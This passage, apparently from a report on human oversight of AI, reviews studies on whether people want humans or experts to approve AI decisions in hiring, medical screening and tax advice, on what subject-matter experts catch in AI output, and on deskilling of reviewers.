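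None of the systems had an AI that decided by default while a human supervised. The closest was an AI that decided alone but allowed appeals. Under the causal definitions, this is human-on-the-loop oversight, because a rejection takes effect unless someone overrides it. But this human acts only when an applicant complains, whereas the partner looks for bad memos herself. The appeal was worth a little over half as much as human involvement. If the effects of the appeal and the opt-out add up, the two together would be worth about as much as a human decision-maker, but Wang and colleagues don't report how they combine.

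In a 2023 lending experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair people thought the loan decision was. Wang and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suggest that their own result differs partly because they told people who decides rather than who supervises. If that is right, supervision improves people's view of an organisation much less than a human decision does. One experiment with an imagined loan is weak evidence for this, but it fits the Swiss preference for humans who decide.

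### What patients would give up for a human

Patients seem to want good AI performance at least as much as they want a clinician present. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a medical facility where an AI system diagnoses a rash from a photograph. In another conjoint experiment, a clinician's presence raised the probability that people chose a visit by 0.184. The table shows the increase from better AI performance, compared with an AI that performed worse than a general practitioner.

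| AI performance | Change in probability of choice |
|---|---|
| About the same as a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| About the same as a specialist | +0.248 |
| Better than a specialist | +0.325 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends on including a bad AI in the comparison. Improving an AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 0.134, less than the presence of a clinician did. Similarly, in the hiring experiment, cutting wrongful rejections from 20% to 10% had only about half the effect of involving a human. People may therefore insist on a competent AI first and then care more about human involvement than about further improvement in the AI.

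*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies that used choices of this kind. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI in health care. The same caution applies to this result, since a feature can rank first partly because researchers tested it over a wide range.

Bracic and colleagues used the clinician's presence to represent a human in the loop, but they didn't tell respondents whether the clinician had to approve the diagnosis. Their result shows that people want a clinician present, which is compatible with both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. But if patients insist on a clinician, AI can do less for places with too few clinicians.

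Breast cancer screening offers a closer comparison of arrangements. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides if they disagree. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) had 802 people of screening age choose between programmes that differed in how they used AI, accuracy, waiting time, ownership of the AI and other features. In the table, a more negative number means a less attractive arrangement, and each day of waiting counts for −0.030. Dividing an arrangement's number by −0.030 gives how many days sooner results would have to arrive to make up for the change.

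| Who reads the mammograms | Preference, compared with two specialists who both see the AI's results | Days sooner needed |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist and one AI | −0.300 | 10 |
| AI first, and specialists read only those not at very low risk | −0.628 | 21 |
| AI alone | −1.153 | about 38 |

Australian women wait about two weeks for their results, so no programme could deliver them 21 days sooner. Faster results might therefore persuade women, on average, to accept an AI in place of one specialist, but not an AI that clears mammograms without a human reading them. Greater accuracy wouldn't be enough either, because moving from an AI more accurate than 75% of radiologists to one more accurate than all of them was worth about 0.55, less than the 0.628 needed.

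The average combines people who disagree sharply. Pearce and colleagues identified one group (42% of the sample) that was strongly against AI and another (18%) that was concerned about it. The remaining 40% put accuracy above everything else and had no statistically clear objection to an AI that reads mammograms alone. A service that picks the arrangement with the best average score could still lose many of the people who oppose AI.

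Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, studied the reasons for such preferences. They showed 40 Australian women short videos about AI and its performance, then had them discuss four ways of using it in eight online groups. The women rejected AI working alone. They wanted someone to be accountable and able to explain a result, and they worried that radiologists would lose their jobs and skills. Many also found the idea too unfamiliar.

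They disagreed about what keeping humans in control requires. Some said a person had to read every mammogram, which would require human approval of each result. Others thought people could keep control by setting the level of risk below which the AI decides and having radiologists focus on the difficult cases, which would allow human-on-the-loop supervision. Some women also suggested that people review a sample of the low-risk mammograms that only the AI had read, much as the partner reads a sample of released memos.

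Evidence alone changed few minds. Women who were already open to letting the AI clear some mammograms found the performance figures persuasive, but those who thought a human should read each one did not. Some women chose an arrangement because it seemed realistic, given that they expected health services to introduce AI anyway. An organisation that counts these women as supporters would overestimate approval for the arrangement.

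Most patients in surveys elsewhere didn't want AI to work without a physician. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,534 patients at a breast clinic, 61% agreed to have both a radiologist and an AI read their mammogram, but 66.9% disagreed with AI as the sole reader. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies that asked cancer patients about care from AI, from physicians or from both. Most patients preferred physicians who use AI as support, though some would trust an AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

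Women's preferences for how AI is used in breast screening vary by country. According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, most women of screening age in Serbia wanted radiologists to read mammograms without AI, whereas women in Norway preferred one radiologist together with AI, and women in the Netherlands and Italy preferred a radiologist to read first and AI second. Women in the UK gave the least support to using AI to sort cases, but neither approved nor rejected replacing human readers altogether.

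### Tasks and people that change the answer

People sometimes prefer AI. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, participants chose between AI, health professionals and both for each of a series of tasks. They favoured AI for collecting and tracking data (50%) and for interpreting it (33%), but favoured health professionals for treatment decisions and personal reflection. Participants who had a better relationship with their health professionals were less inclined to choose AI for treatment decisions, so an organisation's existing relationships may affect which arrangement people accept.

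This suggests that organisations should ask stakeholders about specific tasks rather than about AI in general. A client might be happy for the consultancy's AI to collect invoices and calculate a tax bill under supervision, without a person approving each step, but want the partner to decide whether to challenge the tax office.

In an online experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the 287 participants preferred AI teammates that deferred to them and let them contribute meaningfully. Employees may therefore want the final say because it makes their work more satisfying, whether or not it improves the result for the client. If the consultancy asks only its staff which arrangement they prefer, it may learn more about what makes their work satisfying than about what its clients need.

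Clients differ from patients and job applicants because they choose the consultancy, pay its fees and can move to another firm. A large company whose own tax department checks the memos might accept supervision more readily than a small shop that relies entirely on the partner. Findings about mammograms and hiring are a useful starting point for the firm, but they do not measure what its clients want. Some clients may also want a reviewer who knows tax, which is a separate preference from wanting a human.

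### Fewer errors or fairer treatment

People might want a human involved because they expect fewer mistakes, or because they think a human decision treats them with more respect. Researchers on procedural justice study how people judge the way a decision was made, as well as its result. One account, dating to Thibaut and Walker in 1975, is that people value a fair procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. Another, from Lind and Tyler, is that people also learn from a procedure what their standing is and whether the authority respects them.

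The two accounts make different predictions about appeals. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. They would then reverse 5 rejections per 100 qualified applicants in a hiring system that wrongly rejects 10, and 15 in a system that wrongly rejects 30. An applicant who values appeals only for correcting errors should care much more about them in the system with more errors.

Wang and colleagues found no such increase. The effect of an appeal on people's choices was only 0.001 larger at an error rate of 30% than at 10%, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.022. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 0.05 as negligible. The opt-out and the bias audit also kept roughly the same value.

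Human involvement raised the probability of choice by 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, by 0.289 at 20% and by 0.239 at 30%. If people mainly wanted a human to catch the AI's mistakes, the effect should have grown with the error rate. The fall at 30% is uncertain, because it wasn't statistically significant in a second type of analysis.

The result for appeals is better evidence against the error-correction account than the result for human involvement. The error rate described the whole hiring system, so respondents could have assumed that it already reflected the human's corrections. If the system still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, the human doesn't look like a good safeguard. An appeal comes after the rejection, so it could still correct some of those mistakes.

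Even the result for appeals has other explanations. Wang and colleagues point out that people may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system with so many errors. They may also have taken the offer as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. If procedure does matter for its own sake, the experiment can't show whether people were responding to respect, dignity or distrust of unaccountable systems.

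Older research supports the idea that people care about procedure for more than its results. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could express their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. They also cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much.

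The two motives are harder to separate among patients. In the breast clinic survey, 66.1% of patients preferred a radiologist to review their mammogram even if AI proved more accurate. This preference may still reflect a concern with errors, because patients may answer a question about a more accurate AI without really believing that it would be more accurate. The women in Popic and colleagues' groups trusted radiologists more than AI to guard against mistakes, and many weren't convinced by the evidence they saw.

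*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports that patients preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI alone with more accurate information. However, the paper's text and figure label the two options in opposite ways, so the finding needs confirmation.

Having a human involved doesn't guarantee respectful treatment either. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients mentioned respect for their wishes and autonomy in 125 comments about doctors and 69 about AI. One wrote of doctors, "Does not take my considerations seriously." The same patient complained that AI didn't have enough data about their personal needs.

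An approval gate may do little for people who want someone to listen to them. The consultancy's client never meets the partner during her review and can't tell her about anything missing from the file. The client might feel more respected under supervision with a right to call the partner and have her reconsider the advice, even though fewer memos would get a human check before release. Experiments on appeals make this plausible, but they haven't compared this arrangement with an approval gate.

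### What people say and what they do

Almost all these findings come from what people say they would choose. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and another 12% used experiments within surveys. People who reject an arrangement on a questionnaire may still accept it when they need a job, a diagnosis or a loan.

Wang and colleagues found such a gap in their own sample. On a five-point scale, job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, but their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. An employer therefore can't conclude from a large number of applications that applicants accept its hiring system as legitimate.

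The effect of AI on participation in screening is uncertain, and predictions could differ from actual behaviour. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against people's preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%, but they also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening. Both could be true, because women who agree to join a trial may be more open to AI than women who receive an ordinary invitation.

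Many people also don't know which arrangement they have. Only 21% of Pearce and colleagues' respondents fully knew that two radiologists read each mammogram and that a third settles disagreements. Bracic and colleagues caution that their results assume patients know about the AI and the clinician's role, though clinics rarely tell them. People who have never heard how an organisation checks its work can't react to a change from approval to supervision unless a mistake reveals it.

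When people know a human is involved, they can be readier to rely on a system even if the human doesn't improve it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova, which found that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but reduced their accuracy. An organisation that chooses its arrangement by popularity alone could therefore end up with more mistakes.

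The consultancy could learn more from its clients' choices than from another questionnaire. It could offer them the same type of memo either at five o'clock under the partner's supervision or, for an extra fee, the next day with her approval. For a fair comparison, it would have to tell them how often mistakes get through under each arrangement. If the two error rates were the same, clients who still paid for approval would be paying for something other than accuracy.

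## What a subject-matter expert catches that others miss

The earlier comparison of a generalist with a tax specialist used assumed detection rates. In practice, how much more a specialist catches depends on the kind of fault and how she looks for it.

### What an expert knows

Suppose the consultancy's AI drafts a memo about selling a warehouse. The client's file contains the price and date but doesn't identify the buyer. A tax specialist would ask who it is, because a sale to a relative can have different tax consequences from a sale to a stranger. An office manager reading the same file wouldn't know anything was missing.

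The specialist also knows which assumptions matter. The memo might assume that the sale will close in June and that the client lives in the country. The advice probably still holds if the sale slips to July, but much of it may be wrong if the client moved abroad last year. The two assumptions look equally harmless to a reader who doesn't know tax.

Some wrong answers are plausible enough that careful readers miss them. A tax rate that was correct until last year looks as plausible in a memo as the current one, and it comes from a real regulation. A tax specialist remembers the change, or at least knows that the rate changes often enough to be worth checking.

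The specialist may not be able to write all of this down. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) quotes a description of tacit knowledge as things an expert "does not know he knows". It also describes a study in which Schamoni and colleagues asked clinicians who had managed sepsis patients to decide simulated cases from experience instead of set guidelines. If the consultancy turns its specialist's knowledge into a checklist for generalists, they get only the part she could put into words.

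### Who counts as an expert

Researchers often call people experts without explaining why. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems, which they found by searching titles for terms such as "domain expert". In 51 of the papers, the researchers gave no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts they involved. In 29 of those, Díaz and Smith couldn't infer any criteria either.

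One paper evaluated its system with "experts in biology", who were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Others used board-certified dermatologists, or engineers with more than ten years of experience maintaining machines. Papers with "experts" in the title probably define the term more carefully than most, so its use may be even less consistent in other papers.

When papers did give criteria, they mostly relied on education, certification or occupation. These are easy to verify but are only indirect evidence that someone can find faults in a particular piece of work. A partner with twenty years in property tax may be a beginner in shipping. An organisation that says an expert reviewed its AI's output should therefore say what that person is an expert in.

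### Subject-matter experts and oversight specialists

An organisation could instead use an oversight specialist, who has training in how AI systems fail but may know little about the subject. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes domain experts and oversight experts as the two kinds of people who typically oversee AI.

At the consultancy, an oversight specialist would know that AI systems sometimes invent citations. She could catch an invented regulation by looking it up, without knowing any tax law, but she would probably not ask who was buying the warehouse. The tax specialist would ask about the buyer, but she might trust a neat citation because her human colleagues rarely invent citations.

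Neither kind of knowledge is enough by itself. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues draw on an account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of her own conduct (which fatigue can prevent), and wants to do the job properly. Deep expertise in the subject mainly helps her recognise risks.

Experts in a subject don't automatically know how to supervise an AI that works in it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of psychologists or computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers ran the workshops to produce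 ideas for better software, so they didn't compare how many wrong grades the psychologists and the computer scientists would catch.

### A fault that most experts missed

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared experts and novices on the same data-science task. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, with equal numbers of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They all used the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running a Claude model. The researchers counted eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and confidence.

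Each participant had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The company had previously given the task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. As stated in the instructions, the data contained no record of who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the instructions, it produced a fault called label leakage, in which a model's input already contains the answer the model is supposed to predict.

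In this invented example, the agent has data on evening work. It labels anyone who works more than ten evening hours a week as having left, then trains a model to predict that label from evening hours. The last column shows what actually happened, which is not in the agent's data.

| Employee | Evening hours a week | Agent's label | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | Left | Stayed |
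| Ben | 12 | Left | Left |
| Chloe | 6 | Stayed | Left |
| Dev | 3 | Stayed | Stayed |

The model quickly learns the ten-hour rule and predicts the agent's label correctly for all four employees, so the notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) shows 100% accuracy. But the model has only learned the rule the agent used to make the labels. Its predictions match what really happened for only two of the four employees, which is no better than tossing a coin. The code runs and the score looks excellent, so a reviewer has to ask where the labels came from to find the fault.

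Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of them produced notebooks with label leakage without noticing it. These were four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%). If one more expert had made the error, the experts' rate would have been higher than the novices'. Only two participants showed that they had noticed or avoided the problem, and both were experts who worked as data scientists.

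Experts understood more of what they had built than novices did, averaging 51% on questions about it compared with 22%, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One low-scoring expert had handed the work to several AI agents and ran out of time to review the result.

Experts questioned and steered the agent more than novices did, but they finished less of the work. Two of the eight experts produced code that ran from start to finish with example outputs, compared with half of the novices. Only experts reviewed the agent's work critically, and the four who did completed an average of 16% of the task, compared with 79% for the nine participants who reviewed it superficially. The critical reviewers' notebooks scored higher on validity, at 62% against 52%, but this gain was small compared with the drop in completion.

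Participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without using AI. About 70% noticed that an analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product being studied. But nobody noticed that a passage interpreted a negative correlation when the actual correlations were close to zero. The first fault was visible in the text, but finding the second required checking the text against the numbers. A tax specialist who reads a memo without opening its sources could miss the same kind of fault.

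Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. The participants came from one company and rated their own expertise, and 30 minutes was too short for a thorough review. The experts were also checking work they were trying to finish, whereas the consultancy's partner reviews a finished memo. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that an expert will catch a serious fault just because she has the knowledge to recognise it.

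### What people added in a data-science competition

Expertise seems to have mattered more in a competition that Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentDS Technical Report*. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams worked on 17 prediction tasks from six industries, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital. Teams could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later ran AI systems on the same tasks without human help.

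A team scored 1 for coming first in a task, less for each lower place, and zero for any task it skipped. The best team scored 0.860 overall. The best AI working alone scored 0.510, which would have placed it ninth. Teams that submit an answer always average about 0.5, so the AI did about as well as an average team that attempted the work. The median team's overall score was much lower, at 0.156, but this must largely reflect skipped tasks, so comparing the AI with the median team makes the AI look better than it was.

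The teams' reports describe four ways people improved the results. They diagnosed why an approach was failing before asking the AI to fix it. They added knowledge that wasn't in the data, for example by comparing patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. They rejected elaborate methods the AI proposed when tests showed that these made predictions worse. And they sometimes chose a model with a slightly lower test score because they suspected that the higher-scoring one had adapted to quirks of the data and would do worse on new cases.

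The last of these is hard to automate with a simple rule because the person is overriding the measure everyone else is trying to maximise. A tax specialist does something similar when she distrusts a memo because it would save a client an improbably large amount of tax.

However, Luo and colleagues designed the tasks so that generic methods would perform poorly, which favored industry knowledge. They also gave the AI agents ten minutes per task, while the teams had ten days. They conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but no group worked without AI, so the competition can't show that the combination outperforms people alone.

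It also didn't compare teams with an industry expert to teams without one. Anyone can look up the normal range for a pulse, so some of what Luo and colleagues call domain expertise may have come from good data scientists who read up on the subject.

### Two research papers and their original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a central question from each of two AI papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credit to write a paper. The people who wrote the two original papers were exceptionally well qualified to review the results, because they had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

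They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions. One agent was supposed to find a way to detect when new data differ from what a prediction model can handle. After a few signals from inside the model failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

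AI reviewers had already made much the same objection. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing else would work. But the AI reviews listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. Their own AI reviewer mostly rated the papers "weak reject", while the human experts rejected them outright.

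The experts' advantage here was judging which faults mattered. If an AI reviewer makes fifteen comments on a tax memo, fourteen about wording and one about where the client lives, a specialist knows that the one about residence could overturn the advice. A generalist might correct the wording and add a sentence saying that the advice depends on residence.

The original authors were not neutral judges, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the research questions in their own way, and had helped write the study. The study also didn't have less specialised reviewers grade the papers for comparison. They might have rejected the papers too, since both were hard to read and exceeded the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, but two research questions are still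 a small sample.

### Experts defer and disagree

Experts also follow bad advice, as radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. Experience offers some protection against automation bias, but an organisation can't assume that someone has that protection because they hold a specialist's title.

Experts who resist the AI may still disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

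The two figures are compatible, although the second sounds much worse. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree about 24. Each has then accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, about half of its acceptances. Most of their agreement is on papers that both reject.

Measuring an expert's detection rate requires agreement on which outputs are faulty. The consultancy could have two specialists separately review a sample of disputed memos. If they often disagree, the consultancy needs a shared standard before it can judge either the AI or its reviewers.

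### Whether experts lose their skill

Even a good reviewer may get worse if the AI does most of the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. A physician uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the search.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists (physicians who perform colonoscopies) at four centres in Poland. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for other patients, they found at least one in 22.4%.

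The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. But the study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the endoscopists' skill.

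A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

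| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial showed no clear sign of lasting learning or loss. But it can't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced group's confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

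Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they tested the endoscopists at different times. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. This is only partly reassuring for an organisation that relies on experts to supervise AI, because its experts will use the AI every day, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study.

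A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about the study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues object that endoscopists naturally improve over such a long period, which could hide some loss of skill.

All three studies measured how well physicians find growths on a screen. A tax specialist's skills may fade differently, particularly if she stops researching questions herself and no longer learns about new rules. The consultancy could check for this by having her write a few memos without AI each quarter and asking a colleague to grade them.

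### When the AI outperforms its reviewer

As AI systems improve, specialists will increasingly review work that is better than their own. Suppose the consultancy's AI gets 50 of 1,000 memos wrong, and the tax specialist would get 100 wrong if she answered the questions herself. If their mistakes are unrelated, she would be right on about 45 of the 50 memos the AI gets wrong, and both would be wrong on the other five. She would also be wrong on about 95 of the memos the AI gets right.

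If she replaced the AI's answer with her own whenever they disagreed, she would double the number of faulty memos. But if she investigated each disagreement, she would have 140 memos to examine, containing 45 of the AI's 50 faults. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still help find most of its mistakes.

The specialist has to form her own answer first, and the firm needs a way to settle disagreements, such as checking the regulation or asking the tax office. The benefit also shrinks if she and the AI find the same questions difficult. If she made all the AI's mistakes plus 50 of her own, her disagreements would reveal none of the AI's mistakes.

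Another approach is to divide the judgements between the person and the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), AI raters outperformed human raters at judging whether statements were factually accurate. The best results came from giving the human raters AI assistance, then using either their rating or the AI's, depending on how confident the AI was. This outperformed both people and AI working alone.

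In an invented example, an AI rates 1,000 statements. It correctly rates 95% of the 800 it is confident about and 60% of the other 200, for a total of 880. A person who rated all 1,000 with 80% accuracy would get 800 right. If the person rates only the 200 doubtful statements, still with 80% accuracy, and the AI rates the rest, the total rises to 920.

The improvement depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, as *Human-AI Complementarity* also emphasises. If the AI were right 88% of the time whether or not it was confident, handing 200 statements to the same person would reduce the total to 864. An organisation can't assume that an AI's confidence is a good guide, as the quiz that Gor and colleagues studied showed.

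AI can also help the reviewer find faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses showing human raters critiques written by an AI, but warns that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. At the consultancy, a second AI could list doubtful passages in a memo and link each one to the relevant regulation, without saying whether the memo is right. The specialist would then decide which doubts matter. This division of labour looks promising because the AI reviewers studied by Kirgis and colleagues were better at raising objections than at weighing them.

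Ma and colleagues used an AI similarly to grade their participants' notebooks, but theirs also suggested scores. It gave reasons and cited evidence for each score, and a researcher with data-science expertise checked its grading. The researchers corrected 15 of 160 scores, mostly in the part of the grading that covered label leakage, which the AI sometimes missed. Four experts had missed the same fault in their own notebooks, but the graders had been told to look for it and weren't trying to finish the task themselves. Since nobody graded the notebooks without seeing the AI's scores, the study can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the graders accepted.

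A model that outperforms the specialist on everything in the client's file may still lack facts that aren't in it, such as who is buying the warehouse. The specialist can call the client and ask. If the firm lets the AI question clients directly, she loses some of that advantage, and the firm should measure again how many faults her review catches.

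## Why stakeholders ask for an expert

A client of the tax consultancy who asks for a specialist to review her memo may expect fewer mistakes, though she has probably never seen a figure for how many mistakes a specialist catches. She may also want someone who can explain the advice, someone who stands to lose if it is wrong, or someone whose licence she can look up. The firm needs to know which of these she wants, because a generalist could provide some of them for less money.

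### What the studies compare

Researchers have seldom tested the preference for a deep expert separately from the preference for a human. In medical surveys, the human alternative to AI is usually a physician or a radiologist, so patients who choose the human are also choosing an expert. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, respondents learned whether a human decided but not how well that person knew the job.

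Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer by asking how able people thought a decision-maker was. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers, then ran an online experiment in which 223 participants read about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, using either an AI system alone or a person working with one. Participants rated the person and the AI together as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested the same for integrity. Participants who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also found the process fairer.

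People therefore seem to care whether the human is competent. But the scenarios didn't vary how much the human knew about housing, so participants might have rated an ordinary official as highly as a housing lawyer.

The way researchers ask can also change the answer. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Nagtegaal in which people judged decisions on complex tasks. Participants preferred a person working with AI to a person alone when they saw both options, but not when each saw only one. Likewise, a client choosing between "a tax specialist" and "a member of staff" may express a preference she would never have thought of if the firm had just sent her the memo.

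In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues (2022) on reviews of rejected loan applications, people preferred a human reviewer to an algorithm, but the type and speed of the review reportedly mattered more to them than who carried it out. A borrower might rather put her case to an ordinary member of staff tomorrow than wait a month for a specialist to read her file without speaking to her. The experiment compared humans with algorithms, so it is only indirect evidence about specialists.

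The direct evidence is weak. These studies give good reason to think people want a competent reviewer, but they don't show whether people would pay more or wait longer for a deep expert than for a trained generalist. The consultancy could test this by offering clients different kinds of review at different prices and seeing what makes clients care less about the specialist's title.

| If clients want a specialist because she | Her title should matter less once the firm offers |
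|---|---|
| Catches more errors | A generalist with the same measured error rate |
| Can explain and defend the advice | A call with someone who can answer questions about it |
| Has something to lose | A guarantee that pays the client if the advice is wrong |
| Has credentials they can check | An audited record of the reviewer's past work |

### Fewer errors

Better error detection explains why clients ask for an expert only if experts catch more errors than other reviewers, clients believe they do, and accuracy is a large part of what clients want. Ma and colleagues' experiment showed that an expert's advantage depends on the kind of fault and on whether she looks for it.

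There is some evidence from real decisions that a human reviewer can add information. *Second Opinions* uses data from the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, those who went through verification ended up with higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes to the rates also helped predict who would default, beyond the AI's own prediction. The study covers human reviewers in general, so it can't show how much of the added information came from deep expertise.

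It also shows that better review doesn't always benefit the person who asks for it. A borrower who hoped a human would give her a better deal would, on average, have paid more, because the reviewers were catching errors that cost the lender money. The consultancy's client is in a better position because the partner works for her, and even learning that she owes more tax could save her a penalty.

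People also weigh accuracy against other things they want. *Worse Than Human? (2022)*, a law journal article that tested people's choices between human and algorithmic decision-makers, found that they often preferred the algorithm, particularly when it offered them benefits. Relative costs and benefits influenced their choices even more than relative accuracy did. They also tended to stay with the decision-maker they were given by default, so some clients may ask for a specialist because they have always had one.

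This is evidence that clients don't ask for an expert only to avoid errors, but it doesn't show that errors are unimportant to them. People who say they would accept a less accurate decision-maker for a lower cost may still expect a minimum standard. And in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, perceived ability was one of the things that made a process seem fair.

### Explaining and defending the advice

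A client may have to justify her tax position to her board or to the tax office. A specialist can tell her why an exemption applies, what fact would change the answer and why another reading of the rule is weaker. An office manager who approved the same memo could do little more than repeat its contents. The women in Popic and colleagues' discussion groups similarly wanted radiologists who could explain a result and take responsibility for it.

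Li borrows a distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick that shows when an expert matters most. More data helps when people lack information, but it won't settle a disagreement about what the same information means. Anyone can ask for a sale date that is missing from the client's file. But if the tax office reads "business use" more narrowly than the client does, she needs someone who can argue for her reading.

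An AI system can also produce a fluent argument at any hour, but its explanation may not give the actual grounds for its advice. A client needs those grounds, so she has a practical reason to want a person. Li also argues that an AI can't be sincere, because it has no inner point of view from which to mean what it says, but a client may not care about this philosophical claim.

But if the specialist didn't write the memo, she may not know the grounds either. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI to explore literature and develop research questions. Most were doctoral students, and many had learned to do research before such tools were common. They found it hard to establish where the AI's material came from, and its confident tone made it harder to tell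 which outputs needed the most scrutiny. They devised their own checks, which often added to the work.

Although the study is small and the researchers weren't asked to defend their results, it suggests that knowing a field isn't enough to trace how an AI reached its answer. The partner can defend a conclusion she has worked out from the client's papers, but if she only read the memo and found it plausible, she can tell the client no more than that. A firm that sells the specialist's ability to defend advice therefore has to give her time to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

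### Something to lose

Some tasks, even easy ones, need a particular person to answer for the result. Li calls this accountability anchoring. He argues that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from an identically worded one from an algorithm, because the physician has taken responsibility for hers. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether patients see it that way.

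This explains why clients want an expert in particular only if experts have more to lose than other reviewers and that risk makes them more careful. A tax adviser could lose a licence and a reputation that took twenty years to build, while an office manager who lost her job would probably find similar work elsewhere.

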